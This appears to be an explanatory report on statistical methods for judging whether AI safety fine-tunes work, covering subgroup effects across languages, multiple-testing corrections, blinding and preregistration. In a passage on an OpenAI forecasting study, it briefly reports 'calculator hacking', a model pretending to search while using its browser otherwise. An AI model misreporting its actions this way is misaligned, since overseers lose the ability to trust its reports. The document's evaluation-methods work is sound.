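Evaluators must also choose a scale for the effect. Many statistical programs report an odds ratio for yes-or-no outcomes. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so a probability of 80% gives odds of 4. The FDA uses a hypothetical drug to show how odds ratios can mislead.

| Patients | Success with new drug | Success with placebo | Odds ratio | Difference |
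|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biomarker-positive (half) | 80.0% | 33.3% | 8.0 | 46.7 points |
| Biomarker-negative (half) | 25.0% | 4.0% | 8.0 | 21.0 points |
| Combined | 52.5% | 18.7% | 4.8 | 33.8 points |

The odds ratio is 8.0 in both groups but 4.8 for everyone together, even though the groups are the same size in both arms and chance plays no part. Odds ratios have this property, called non-collapsibility, because the odds for a mixed group are not the average of the odds in its parts. Differences in percentage points are collapsible, so the combined difference of 33.8 points is the average of 46.7 and 21.0, apart from rounding. Relative risks are collapsible too, but hazard ratios can change in the same way as odds ratios.

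With paired prompts the gap can be even larger, because every prompt is its own group. In the example with 120 and 20 discordant prompts, the base model complied with 20% of all prompts and the tuned model with 10%. The odds ratio from these rates is 2.25. But if the fine-tune divides the odds of compliance by the same number on every prompt, the best estimate of that number is 120/20, or 6. A developer could truthfully report that the training cut the odds of harmful compliance by a factor of 2.25 or 6, and most readers would think the model was much safer if they were given the 6.

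The FDA asks companies to state in advance whether they will estimate the effect within groups or across the whole population. For a fine-tune, the simplest choice is to report the difference in percentage points, overall and in each stratum, because with fixed weights the overall difference is always the weighted average of the stratum differences.

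## Subgroup effects that risk strata miss, and other ways to find them

Risk strata reveal differences in a fine-tune's effect only when the effect varies with risk. If a fine-tune helps in one language and does equal harm in another, the pooled outcomes can be exactly alike, and strata built without the labels will then hide both effects.

### Opposite effects that cancel in the pooled outcomes

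In a hypothetical test of 500 English prompts and 500 Thai prompts, the fine-tune lowers the chance of harmful compliance from 40% to 20% on every English prompt and raises it from 20% to 40% on every Thai prompt. The table gives the expected results if the evaluator samples the two models' answers independently.

| | English | Thai | Visible without labels? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both models complied | 40 | 40 | Yes |
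| Exactly one complied | 220 | 220 | Yes |
| Neither complied | 240 | 240 | Yes |
| Pooled compliance rate | 30% | 30% | Yes |
| Only the base model complied | 160 | 60 | No |
| Only the tuned model complied | 60 | 160 | No |

The two languages look the same to a label-blind analyst, so no algorithm has a basis for splitting on language, however many prompts it is given. If the languages share a stratum, 220 discordant prompts favour each model and the measured effect is zero. An evaluator who compares the languages after unblinding finds opposite effects of 20 points in the two languages, each with a standard error of 2.8 points. The difference between these effects is ten times its own standard error.

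Strata based on earlier models' results miss different effects. If those models behave like the base model, they comply more often in English, so their scores do separate the languages in this example. But such strata would miss the effect of a fine-tune that starts from 30% compliance in both languages and moves English to 10% and Thai to 50%. There the pooled rates are 20% and 40%, so a label-blind algorithm could tell the languages apart. An analyst who used both kinds of information could catch both cases, but only by comparing the base model's rate with the pooled rate. That is the subtraction that undoes the blind, which hides the groups where a fine-tune did badly as well as those where it did well.

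Real results can come close to this pattern. In the Olmo model that Neuwinger and colleagues tested, harmful compliance fell sharply in Korean and seemed to rise in Amharic. The Korean rate was 33 points higher than the Amharic rate before training and 20 points lower after it, so the two rates differ by only six points when results from before and after training are pooled.

Fukui (2026), in *Alignment as Iatrogenesis*, reports that a safety instruction had opposite effects in English and Japanese. In 150 simulated conversations, each among ten AI agents, Fukui varied how many agents were told to refuse harmful or coercive scenarios and protect vulnerable people. With more instructed agents, an index of harmful group behaviour fell by 1.8 standard deviations in English and rose by 0.8 in Japanese (p = 0.038). The treatment was an instruction, not a fine-tune, and the index counts keywords.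 When Fukui tried three model families, the fall in English appeared in all of them, but the rise in Japanese appeared in only one model.

### Risk modelling and effect modelling

*The predictive approaches to treatment effect heterogeneity (PATH) statement* (Kent, Paulus and colleagues, 2020) describes two ways of predicting how much different patients will benefit from a treatment. Risk modelling predicts the outcome from many characteristics at once, without using the treatment labels, and then compares the treatments at each level of risk. 5-STAR forms its strata this way. Effect modelling includes the treatment labels in the regression, along with interaction terms that let the treatment's effect depend on particular characteristics. In the example above, an interaction between the model label and language would detect the opposite effects.

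The panel of 16 experts behind the statement recommends risk modelling when a trial shows an overall effect, but is much more cautious about effect modelling. Trials usually have too few patients to detect interactions reliably, and researchers can test many interactions but seldom know beforehand which to expect. A flexible model can therefore show benefit in some patients and harm in others even when the treatment has no effect. The panel limited its recommendations on effect modelling to characteristics with highly credible evidence that they modify the effect, and expects such cases to be rare.

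In a companion paper, Kent, van Klaveren and colleagues (2020) also advise caution about any subgroup result from a trial with no overall effect. That would be a reason not to look further in the English and Thai example, where the average effect is zero. But they make an exception for treatments that can both cause and prevent the outcome, such as carotid artery surgery, which prevents some strokes and causes others. A safety fine-tune that raises harmful compliance in some languages falls under this exception.

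Risk modelling has worked well in medicine. *Risk and treatment effect heterogeneity* reanalysed 32 large trials in 39 analyses, because some trials had several outcomes or patient groups. For each analysis, the researchers built a risk model from both arms without treatment labels, then divided the patients into quarters by predicted risk. The outcome rate in the highest-risk quarter was 1.8 to 50.7 times the rate in the lowest, with a median of 4.3.

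They then looked at 18 treatment comparisons with a significant overall effect. The relative effect varied significantly with risk in only one, which compared metformin with placebo for preventing diabetes. Chance alone would produce about one such result in 18, but this p-value was 0.0008, which stays below 0.05 even when multiplied by 18. Absolute benefits varied more. The reduction in risk was typically 5.1 percentage points larger in the highest-risk quarter than in the lowest, and the difference exceeded ten points in a quarter of the comparisons.

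These results support reporting effects by risk stratum, but they provide little evidence about opposite effects. Kent, Nelson and colleagues note that few of the treatments were likely to cause the outcome they were meant to prevent. The reanalysis also tested only whether effects changed with risk, so it could not detect a characteristic that changes the effect without changing risk.

*Predictive Modeling of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects in RCTs* (Selby, Maas and colleagues, 2025) describes, for example, an analysis of several pneumonia trials in which steroids lowered deaths overall. Effect modelling predicted no benefit for nearly half the patients, those with low levels of an inflammation marker called C-reactive protein, which the risk model did not include. Risk strata can still find opposite effects when the trait that changes the treatment's effect also predicts risk. In trials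 of high-dose heparin for COVID-19, patients who needed less help with breathing were at lower risk and seemed to benefit, while the highest-risk patients seemed to be harmed.

Selby and colleagues reviewed 65 reports that cited the PATH statement and modelled trial data. They judged 20 of 23 claims from risk models credible (87%), but only 10 of 31 from effect models (32%). The comparison favours risk models partly because the scoring rewards having a single modifier with prior support, and a risk score is nearly always such a modifier. Other evidence that effect models are unreliable does not depend on the scoring. Two teams applied the same type of algorithm to the same pair of blood-pressure trials, and only one team found that the treatment effect varied. In another report, the evidence for varying effects changed with the algorithm's random seed.

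A stratum's effect is also only an average. Rekkas, Rijnbeek and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating individualized treatment effects from randomized controlled trials*, note that patients in the same risk stratum can differ substantially in how much they benefit. They cite earlier simulations in which effect models separated high-benefit from low-benefit patients better when real interactions existed, but often misjudged the size of the benefit. An evaluator who wants to know how effects differ across languages or attack techniques therefore needs another method besides risk strata.

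### Naming a few effect modifiers in advance

The simplest addition to risk strata is a short list of characteristics across which the evaluator expects the effect to differ. Kent, van Klaveren and colleagues endorse five criteria for judging a claim that an effect differs between subgroups: earlier evidence for the difference, a small number of planned subgroups, a direction stated in advance, cut-offs fixed in advance for any continuous measure, and a low p-value. The evaluator can meet the first four before seeing any results.

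For a fine-tune, one natural candidate is whether the training data included the prompt's language. Neuwinger and colleagues left 16 languages out of their training data, so an evaluator could predict a smaller fall in harmful compliance in those 16 and test the prediction once. If d₁ and d₂ are the effects in the two groups and V₁ and V₂ their variances, the interaction test is

z = (d₁ − d₂)/√(V₁ + V₂).

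The main drawback of comparing effects between subgroups is the sample size required. When the evaluator splits the prompts into two equal groups, each group's estimate has twice the variance of the overall estimate, and subtracting one from the other doubles the variance again. Detecting a difference as large as the overall effect therefore takes four times as many prompts. Kent and colleagues give the same figure for patients and call it a favourable case, because real subgroups are seldom equal in size and the differences are usually smaller than the overall effect. If one group holds a share p of the prompts, the multiple is 1/[p(1 − p)], which is 61 for one language out of 60 (p = 1/60).

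This method finds only differences that someone thought of. Nothing in the earlier evidence suggested a difference in Amharic, and an evaluator who had listed only Korean and Swahili would have missed it. A longer list covers more possibilities but brings back the problem of running many tests.

### Correcting for many tests

An evaluator can test every language if the significance threshold is adjusted for the number of tests. Holm's method ranks the p-values from smallest to largest. With m tests, it compares the smallest with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on. It stops at the first p-value above its threshold. This keeps the chance of any false positive at or below 5%, however the tests are related.

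The Benjamini–Hochberg method is more lenient. It compares the k-th smallest p-value with 0.05k/m, finds the largest one below its threshold, and accepts that result and all those with smaller p-values. This limits the expected share of false positives among accepted results to 5% if the tests are independent or positively related in a certain way. The table shows the results of both methods for ten languages.

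| Rank | p-value | Holm threshold | Benjamini–Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.0050 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.0056 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.0063 | 0.015 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.0071 | 0.020 |
| 5 | 0.024 | 0.0083 | 0.025 |
| 6 | 0.041 | 0.0100 | 0.030 |
| 7 to 10 | Above 0.20 | | |

Six languages are significant without correction, five with Benjamini–Hochberg and two with Holm.

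Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal*, show how much a correction can change an evaluation's conclusions. They divided 190 harmful requests into an instruction, such as "write a script", and the harmful action it refers to. They then translated one part or the other into Chinese or Spanish and compared how often models refused. The comparison is paired, like a test of a fine-tune, but between two wordings instead of two models. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek, three of the four differences in refusal were about 5.3 percentage points and the fourth was −0.5. None was significant after Holm's correction for the six planned tests.

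They later added two more models as an exploratory extension. For one of these, Mistral Small 4, the Spanish difference was 13.7 points (interval 8.4 to 18.9), which survived a correction for all 12 tests. The interval implies a standard error of about 2.7 points, so the difference is about five standard errors from zero. It would survive a correction for thousands of tests, so the model's late addition matters little. If the results for the first two models were about as precise, a difference of 5.3 points would have a p-value near 0.05, but the smallest of six p-values has to be below 0.0083 to survive correction. The study could therefore easily have missed real differences of five points in those models.

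Correcting for many groups makes an effect in any one of them harder to detect. With 59 languages, the smallest two-sided p-value must be below 0.00085. Under the exact coin-flip test, that requires at least 12 discordant prompts, all favouring the same model, compared with six for a single uncorrected test. The rise in Amharic may rest on only three harmful answers, in which case it could not pass even the uncorrected test.

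The evaluator must also decide which tests to correct together. The clinical study whose safety gains depended on the judge corrected its 13 subgroup tests as one set. Fukui applied Holm's method within separate families of planned comparisons and marked other comparisons as exploratory. Separate families are reasonable when they answer separate questions, but they weaken the overall protection against false positives. If a fine-tune had no effect, an evaluator who divided 40 independent tests into eight families of five would have a 34% chance of at least one false positive. Corrections also can't account for tests that the evaluator ran but didn't count.

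Strict correction also makes it harder to detect harm. A false claim of improvement in Thai may lead a developer to release an unsafe model, while a false alarm requires some extra testing. An evaluator could reasonably use Holm for claims of improvement and Benjamini–Hochberg for a list of languages to investigate further.

### Searching one part of the prompts and testing on another

A third approach is to divide the prompts at random into two parts before looking at any results. The evaluator searches the first part with the labels visible, trying any combination of characteristics, and writes down the most promising subgroup before testing it on the second part. Chance patterns in the first part don't influence the second, so an ordinary test is valid and the search doesn't exaggerate the estimated effect. All versions of a request have to go into the same part, as when splitting prompts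 to repair a risk score.

Estimates taken straight from a search can be badly inflated, as they were for the most discriminating HarmBench prompts. The same happens to the estimated effect in a language that an evaluator picks because the fine-tune seemed to work best there.

Splitting wastes data if the evaluator already has a fixed list of subgroups. For example, an evaluator might have 20 subgroups of 100 prompts each, with 30% of the prompts discordant. The fine-tune lowers harmful compliance by 15 points in one subgroup and has no effect in the others.

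| Method (one-sided tests) | Chance of finding the real effect |
|---|---|
| Test all 20 subgroups on all the prompts, with a threshold of 0.05/20 | 52% |
| Pick the best subgroup in one half, then test it in the other with a threshold of 0.05 | 36% |

The second figure is low because the evaluator has to succeed twice. The real effect looks largest in the first half only 56% of the time, and the second half then confirms it 64% of the time. Splitting is worthwhile when nobody can count the possible subgroups, for example when an evaluator reads the tuned model's failures and looks for anything they have in common.

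An evaluator could cheat by trying several random splits and reporting only the one that worked, so the plan should fix the seed before the evaluator sees any scores.

### Pulling extreme estimates towards the average

The methods so far decide whether a subgroup differs. A hierarchical model estimates how much all the subgroups differ, and treats the most extreme estimates as partly due to luck. It assumes that the true effects in different languages vary around a common average with some variance τ², and estimates that variance from the data. The adjusted effect in language i is

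wdᵢ + (1 − w)d̄, where w = τ²/(τ² + Vᵢ),

d̄ is the average effect and Vᵢ is the variance of the language's own estimate. A precise estimate keeps most of its value, while an imprecise one moves most of the way to the average. Statisticians call this partial pooling.

For example, suppose harmful compliance falls by ten points on average, and the effect has a standard deviation of five points between languages. The evaluator measures a rise of ten points in each of two languages. The first language has few prompts and a standard error of ten points, so w is 0.2 and the adjusted estimate is a fall of six points. The second has a standard error of two points, so w is 0.86 and the adjusted estimate is a rise of about seven points.

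*Knowing When to Stop* (2026) uses hierarchical models to decide when an evaluation has enough data. It reports that partial pooling gives more stable group estimates than treating all groups as identical or as unrelated, especially when some groups have far more data than others. *From Unsupervised Subgroups to Hypothetical State-Intervention Policies* (2026), a study of health data, warns that estimating small groups separately can exaggerate the differences between them. It accepts a subgroup only if the hierarchical model gives a high enough probability that the benefit exceeds a preset threshold.

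AI evaluators have started to use these models, though mostly for capabilities and reliability. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) compares novices who had a language model with novices who had only the internet, on five laboratory tasks. The researchers fitted some models with a separate effect for each task and others with partial pooling, and chose a partially pooled model for the main estimates because it better predicted results left out of the fit.

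*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) pools the subdomains within a domain but keeps the domains separate. If a domain's expected success rate is μ and its prior counts as ν observations, a subdomain with C correct answers out of N has an estimated rate of (C + μν)/(N + ν). With μ = 0.9 and ν = 20, a subdomain with three correct answers out of five has an estimated rate of 84% instead of 60%.

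The safety risk is that the statistical model hides real harm in a small group. In the example with few prompts, the adjusted estimate was a six-point fall in harmful compliance, but the model still gives a 9% chance that it rose. An evaluation report that printed only the adjusted estimate would leave out that 9% chance. The overall average can also be the wrong one to adjust towards. If a fine-tune works in the languages it was trained on and fails in the others, pulling the estimate for an untrained language towards the overall average makes the fine-tune look safer in that language than it is. Using separate averages for trained and untrained languages reduces the problem, but the evaluator has to know about the grouping first.

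### Searching freely and confirming on fresh prompts

All this effort may seem unnecessary when new data are easy to collect. Recruiting and following another thousand patients can take years, but two models can answer another thousand prompts in an afternoon. An evaluator could ignore blinding, search the first results in every possible way, and write new prompts for any subgroup that looked interesting. If the tuned model seems worse on Thai role-play prompts, the evaluator can check with a single test on 500 new ones. This procedure can find the opposite effects that label-blind strata hide, without giving up data to a split.

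Medical evidence supports the idea. Selby and colleagues identified ten credible effect models, nine of which had been checked on patients from outside the original data. The objection is largely right when an evaluator can produce more prompts of the same kind, because confirming a subgroup claim on fresh prompts protects it at least as well as blinding does and allows a much wider search.

But some prompts are hard to replace. Questions that test for dangerous knowledge of biology or chemistry need expert authors, and new ones often duplicate old ones. Automatic methods can also lose these prompts. Zhou and colleagues began with 300 harmful requests, kept only those whose parts they could identify reliably, and had a language model check that each translated version preserved the original intent, which left 190 requests. The chemical and biological requests fell from 20 to 3, mostly because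 the checking model returned empty replies. All 45 copyright requests were lost, and the model rejected 24 of them even in the original, unchanged English.

New responses to the same prompts can partly make up for a shortage of prompts. If only 20 expert-written questions exist, the evaluator can search one run of both models for a subgroup and test that subgroup on a second run. The result applies only to those 20 questions. A second run also adds almost nothing at a temperature of zero, the setting Zhou and colleagues used.

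Fresh prompts can also come from a different population. *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) tested a version of Qwen3-8B whose safety training used only high-resource languages, those with plenty of text to train on. Attacks succeeded 5.88% of the time on one multilingual prompt set, AdvBench-x, and 23.39% on another, MultiJail. An evaluator who found a problem on MultiJail and tried to confirm it on AdvBench-x might see nothing and wrongly conclude that the first result was luck. Confirming an effect on a different set is stronger evidence, because it shows that the effect is not limited to one source of prompts. But testing whether the original result was luck requires new prompts from the same authors or process, with the same filters.

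Evaluators may also reuse a confirmation set instead of writing a new one each time. If a team tests ten equally safe versions of a fine-tune on the same set, with independent errors of two points each, the best-scoring version will look about three points safer than it is. A developer who adjusts training after each result gradually fits the model to that set, even without training on its prompts.

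New prompts for every test would prevent this, but an evaluator could still hide failed tests. An evaluator who tests five subgroups with no real effect, each on fresh prompts, has a 23% chance of confirming at least one at the 5% level. If the report mentions only the success, readers will see a subgroup found in one set of prompts and confirmed in another. They need a record of all five attempts to judge that result.

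## Keeping the plan and the blind in practice

A dated public plan supplies part of that record by showing which tests the evaluators meant to run. Readers still have to trust that the evaluators ran those tests and that whoever formed the strata could not see the labels. Evaluators can give readers more reason to trust both by splitting the work between people.

### Who does what, and in what order

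Two people and a judge can run a label-blind comparison. One person, the key holder, runs the models and keeps the table that links each response to a model. The other, the analyst, forms the strata.

| Step | Who | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Freeze | Both | Register the prompts, covariate values, judge, decoding settings, stratum rules, main test and weights |
| 2. Generate | Key holder | Run both models, give each response a random identifier and lock away the table of labels |
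| 3. Score | Judge | Score the responses in random order, without the models' names |
| 4. Pool | Key holder's script | Add the two scores for each prompt and send the analyst only the totals |
| 5. Stratify | Analyst | Apply the registered rules to the totals and the covariates |
| 6. Seal | Analyst | Publish a hash of the file that assigns prompts to strata |
| 7. Unblind | Key holder | Release the table of labels |
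| 8. Report | Both | Publish the counts and effect for every stratum, and every departure from the plan |

The analyst should not have seen the base model's earlier scores and should never read the responses, since either could reveal the labels.

A hash is a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file. Changing one character of the file produces a completely different hash, and nobody can work back from the hash to the file. The analyst can therefore publish the hash without publishing dangerous prompts, and anyone who later receives the file can check that it hasn't changed. If the file is short enough for someone to guess its contents, the analyst should add a line of random characters to it before calculating the hash.

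The key holder should also publish a hash of the label table before the judge starts, and a hash of the scores before the analyst receives the totals. Otherwise, a key holder who wanted a better result could swap the labels on a few discordant prompts after seeing the strata, and the analyst's hash would still match. Hashes can't show who looked at what, so if the analyst and the key holder share an office and a login, the blind depends on their honesty.

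A run may not follow the settings that were frozen for it. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras found that Gemini 2.5 Pro had answered 2,000 prompts meant for Gemini 3 Pro, and that 66 stored prompts for another model belonged to different test items. He excluded all of these records. A configuration error had also cut the output limit he had registered for some conditions from 2,048 tokens to 1,024. The key holder should check which model answered, and with which settings, before anyone sees a score.

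The plan also needs a rule for empty responses, because they can reverse a result. *IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) compared six models' answers to patients and doctors about the same clinical problems, on a scale from 0 (the answer leaves out nothing important) to 4 (it gives no help at all). GPT-5.2 returned 17 empty responses to doctors and one to patients, nearly all because it had hit the output limit. If empty responses score 4, its answers to doctors left out more than its answers to patients, by 0.52 points, but if they are excluded, as the registered rule requires, its answers to patients left out more, by 0.41 points.

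A rehearsal can catch many mistakes before the real analysis. The key holder can give the analyst a table of fake labels, swapped at random within each prompt, and the analyst can run the whole analysis and fix whatever breaks. Any effect that appears in the rehearsal is due to chance or a bug. For the scaffolding study, Gringras ran about 5% of the cases as an engineering pilot and discarded the results before the analysis.

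### How four AI studies changed their plans

Researchers seldom follow a registered plan exactly. Four AI studies from 2026 show the kinds of changes they make and how much readers can learn from an honest account of them.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, OpenAI researchers Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tried to forecast how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave in ordinary use. They took real conversations with earlier models, had GPT-5.4 write the next reply, and counted how many replies a grader model put into each of 20 categories of misbehaviour. They then compared these forecasts with the rates they measured after release.

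They registered two main predictions, that their forecasts would be more accurate than assuming GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as the previous model, and more accurate than forecasts based on "Challenging Prompts", a set of prompts that had provoked misbehaviour before. The researchers filed the plan on 6 March, before the release. After the release they made the simulation more realistic, and on 20 April they registered new forecasts without changing the categories, hypotheses or tests. They report that nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until 21 April.

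They then found two errors. One was in the code for the rival forecasts, and fixing it made those forecasts stronger. The other was a typo in the previous model's rate of fabricated facts, entered as 74 per 100,000 replies instead of 267.7. Correcting it also hurt their own method.

| Version of the analysis | p-value against the previous model's rates | p-value against Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
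| 6 March, before release | 0.64 | 0.135 |
| 20 April, before anyone saw the outcomes | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| Final, with both errors corrected | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The second comparison covers nine categories and uses a sign-flip test like the one for discordant prompts. There are 2⁹ = 512 ways to flip the signs, and the three p-values correspond to 69, 3 and 24 of them. Williams and colleagues made the final corrections after seeing the outcomes, so they say the 0.047 in the last row is not confirmation, though a reader who saw only that row might take it that way.

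The April amendment is harder to judge. It turned a nonsignificant result into a strong one, which is legitimate if nobody had yet looked at the outcomes. But OpenAI already held the data from real use, so outsiders have to take the team's word for when the amendment was made. Publishing all three rows helps, since readers who distrust the amendment can use the March forecasts. The team also reported its worst miss, which was on "calculator hacking", where a model uses its browser as a calculator while pretending to search. It predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the measured rate was 35.2.

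*Safety Under Scaffolding* compares models that answer directly with the same models inside scaffolds, software that may split up a task or have a second agent criticise the answer. Gringras lists nine departures from the study's registration, four of which he had resolved by the final version. The rest include a different statistical model, a sixth AI model and far fewer alternative analyses than planned. He also added a test of sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users, after realising that the questions he had registered to measure it tested factual knowledge.

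The main result hardly depends on these changes. A scaffold that splits up tasks lowered measured safety by 7.3 percentage points, or by 7.4 without GPT-5.2, whose temperature he could not set as planned. The other two scaffolds had effects of only 0.8 points each, and whether those effects were significant depended on which models he included. He also reports that only one of his four predictions about particular benchmarks held up.

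The study's second phase gives weaker evidence. Small exploratory tests, with 50 cases per condition, shaped the hypotheses Gringras registered for this phase, though not the four main hypotheses of the first phase. This is a normal use of exploratory work if the next test uses new data. The second plan called for new test items, but all 600 items he used were also in the main dataset, and he did not run the registered tests. He therefore treats the second phase as purely descriptive.

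Gringras's *IatroBench* compares the registered analysis with the actual one. The plan was for Claude Opus 4.6 to score every response in the main run, with pilot data excluded. Opus scored only 245 of the 3,600 main responses, and the other 540 scores in the analysis came from a pilot. Gringras also added a system prompt where the plan had none.

The most serious departure was a check that never took place, which readers know only because the table lists it. Gringras had planned to revise the scoring instructions if doctors did not agree well enough with Claude's scores. Two doctors scored 100 responses, but Claude had scored only seven of them. On those seven, Claude's average harm score was 1.43, while the doctors' averages were 0.14 and zero. Part of that difference comes from the doctors' rubric, which was more lenient towards refusals that offered the user some other way forward. Even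 so, the planned check might have changed the study's main measurements.

In *Answering in the User's Variety*, Kou, Li and colleagues (2026) studied whether language models adapt to users who write in different varieties of English. Their main finding was that in all ten model families, preference tuning, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse replies, favoured matching a user's British or Australian spelling over matching African American English or Singlish. But they chose the test behind that finding after registering their plan. The statistical model they had registered gives an effect in the same direction in nine families, with a confidence interval that excludes zero in only two.

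Kou and colleagues also registered a prediction that models would adapt more when trained on more pairs that rewarded adapting. Adding 1,000, 5,000 or 20,000 pairs had no detectable effect on features outside the training. The researchers then tested 60,000 pairs, which worked in all four training runs. Extending the experiment was reasonable, and the larger number may well have a real effect. Because of the registration, readers can see that the amounts chosen in advance failed and that the successful one was added later.

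In all four studies, registering the plan made departures from it visible but did not prevent them. A developer who wants to know whether a fine-tune works in Korean can use that information if someone compares the report with the plan.

### Whether registered plans reduce selective reporting

Medicine has required registration for longer than any other field. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*, examined 55 large, US government-funded trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, when the main US trial registry opened, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published later.

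Registration probably explains some of the drop, because researchers could no longer choose the main outcome after seeing the results. But other things also changed between the two periods. For example, ordinary care for heart disease improved, which left new treatments less room to show a benefit.

Registration also does little if nobody checks. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) compared the outcomes reported for 67 trials in five leading medical journals with the outcomes registered. On average, the trials correctly reported 76% of their registered main outcomes and 55% of their secondary ones, and each added about five undeclared new outcomes. The team wrote to the journals about 58 of the trials, and the journals published 23 of the letters.

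The best evidence on how detailed a plan must be comes from economics. Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024), in *Do Preregistration and Preanalysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, collected 15,992 test statistics from randomised experiments in 15 leading journals. If researchers try different analyses until one is significant, too many results land just past the significance threshold. This excess was about as large in registered studies as in unregistered ones, but significantly smaller in studies with a complete analysis plan.

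The economists chose whether to write detailed plans, so the careful ones may have been more likely to do so. The finding still makes sense, because an evaluator could register only "we will test whether the fine-tune reduces harmful compliance" and still choose the judge, the strata and the weights later. Specifying the covariate list, the algorithm settings and the rule for missing scores limits those choices.

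### Choices that blinding does not cover

Evaluators make several influential choices before there are any labels to hide, and one after the labels are out.

| Choice | How it can flatter a fine-tune | What the plan can require |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint, a version of the model saved during training | The developer tests several and submits the one that looks safest | Choose it on separate prompts and publish a hash of its weights |
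| Prompt set | The developer picks the set on which the training looks best | Name every set in advance and report all of them |
| Judge | Some judges see a large improvement where others see a small one | Name one judge for the main result and report a second |
| Random seed | The developer reruns the training or the test until a good result appears | Report all runs, or draw the seed publicly after registration |
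| Publication | Only favourable evaluations appear | Agree to publish before unblinding |

The choice of benchmark and question format can matter more than the choice of strata. In Gringras's scaffolding study, a scaffold that split up the task lowered scores by 19 points on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, but raised them by 7 points on a test of whether models refuse the right requests. A developer could describe the scaffold as harmful or beneficial by reporting only one of these benchmarks, without any subgroup analysis. Asking the same sycophancy questions in open-ended rather than multiple-choice form raised the measured safety rate by almost 20 points, although the scoring methods also differed.

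The judge had a similar influence in *IatroBench*. For the five models other than GPT-5.2, the average gap between what patients and doctors received was 0.38 points when Claude Opus 4.6 scored the answers in detail and 0.22 when Gemini 3 Flash was the judge. It was 0.07 with GPT-5.2, which scored a smaller sample, and that result was consistent with no gap. Claude's scores showed the largest gap in its own answers, 0.65 points, while Gemini 3 Flash's scores showed a gap of 0.06 there. Gringras had named his judges in advance, so nobody picked them for these results. But someone who already knew how strict each judge was could have named the one most likely to give the result they wanted.

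Results also vary with the training seed. When Kou and colleagues repeated their training with 60,000 added pairs, their measure of adaptation rose by 0.090, 0.023, 0.030 and 0.027 in the four runs. A team that stopped after the first run would have reported an effect about twice the average. A developer who trains a safety fine-tune four times and evaluates only the best version risks a similar overestimate, and a label-blind analyst could not detect it.

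### Why private reruns are worse than repeated trials

A developer who owns both models may not have to tell anyone about an evaluation, so it could repeat one in secret until it gets a good result. A drug company can't do this with a trial, because hospitals, ethics committees and patients all know about it.

Suppose a fine-tune has no effect, and each properly blinded evaluation has a 5% chance of a false positive. A developer who repeats the evaluation with fresh random draws has a 51% chance of getting at least one false positive within 14 attempts. With 1,000 prompts, that takes only 28,000 responses. If the developer publishes only the evaluation that succeeded, the result will be misleading even if every evaluation had sealed strata and an honest analyst.

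Registration alone does not prevent a developer from running the evaluation privately, finding a random seed that gives a good result, and then registering a plan that names that seed. If the models run with the same seed and settings, the official evaluation will reproduce the lucky result. To prevent this, the plan can take the seed from a public random number that nobody knows yet, such as the result of a lottery draw the week after registration.

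A more general solution is to register the plan before one of the models exists. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes this for researchers who use language models to label data. Such researchers can otherwise keep changing the prompt or the settings until the labels support the conclusion they want. Under the proposal, they fix everything in advance and run the analysis on the first suitable model released afterwards.

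They tested this on two tasks with known answers. In the first, models labelled 100 peer reviews from 2020 as human or AI-written, and the researchers assumed people had written them all. In the second, models read 100 pairs of food diaries and chose the day with fewer calories. The second day should be the correct answer about half the time. The researchers tried 11 combinations of prompts and settings. They counted a combination as a successful hack if a model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written or chose the second day at least 53% of the time.

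They followed their own advice and registered the experiment on 25 March 2026. Of the seven hacks that had worked on the last model released before that date, six failed on Grok 4.20, the first suitable model released after it. The table gives the results for all 20 models in the study, 14 from before the registration and six from after it.

| Task | Successful hacks with a later model to test | Failed on the next model | 95% interval |
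|---|---|---|---|
| Peer reviews | 23 | 17 (74%) | 54% to 88% |
| Food diaries | 44 | 32 (73%) | 58% to 84% |

The protection was weaker when the researcher registered the most promising hack instead of a random one, though at least 60% of these hacks still failed. Four of the six later models were open to at least one hack, so waiting for a new model without committing to a plan would not have helped much.

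The diary result needs some care because 53% is a low threshold. A fair coin lands heads at least 53 times in 100 about 31% of the time. Across all the models and settings that gave usable answers, 44 of 184 results (24%) met the threshold. Hacks that had worked on one model met it on the next 27% of the time, which is only slightly more often. Many of these hacks may therefore have worked by luck, and they might also have failed on the same model with new diaries. In the review task, hacks carried over to the next model 26% of the time, compared with an overall rate of 12%, so some of them did exploit a weakness that models share.

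An evaluator studying a particular fine-tune can't test the next model instead, but the method can protect other parts of the comparison. The plan could name the first suitable model released after registration as the judge, so the evaluator can't try several judges beforehand. A developer who claims that a training recipe works in general could commit to testing it on the next base model. Thomas and colleagues put the median wait for a new model at about ten days. A researcher could still register many plans privately and reveal only the one that worked, but some registries guard against this by blocking near-duplicates or making every plan public after a set period.

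### What outside evaluators and logs can do

An outside evaluator can take most of the open choices away from the developer. If the evaluator writes the prompts, keeps them private, picks the judge and runs both models, the developer can't rerun the comparison. The two sides can also agree before unblinding that the evaluator will publish the result, whatever it is. The developer still decides which checkpoint to hand over and whether to allow the test, so the agreement should cover those choices too.

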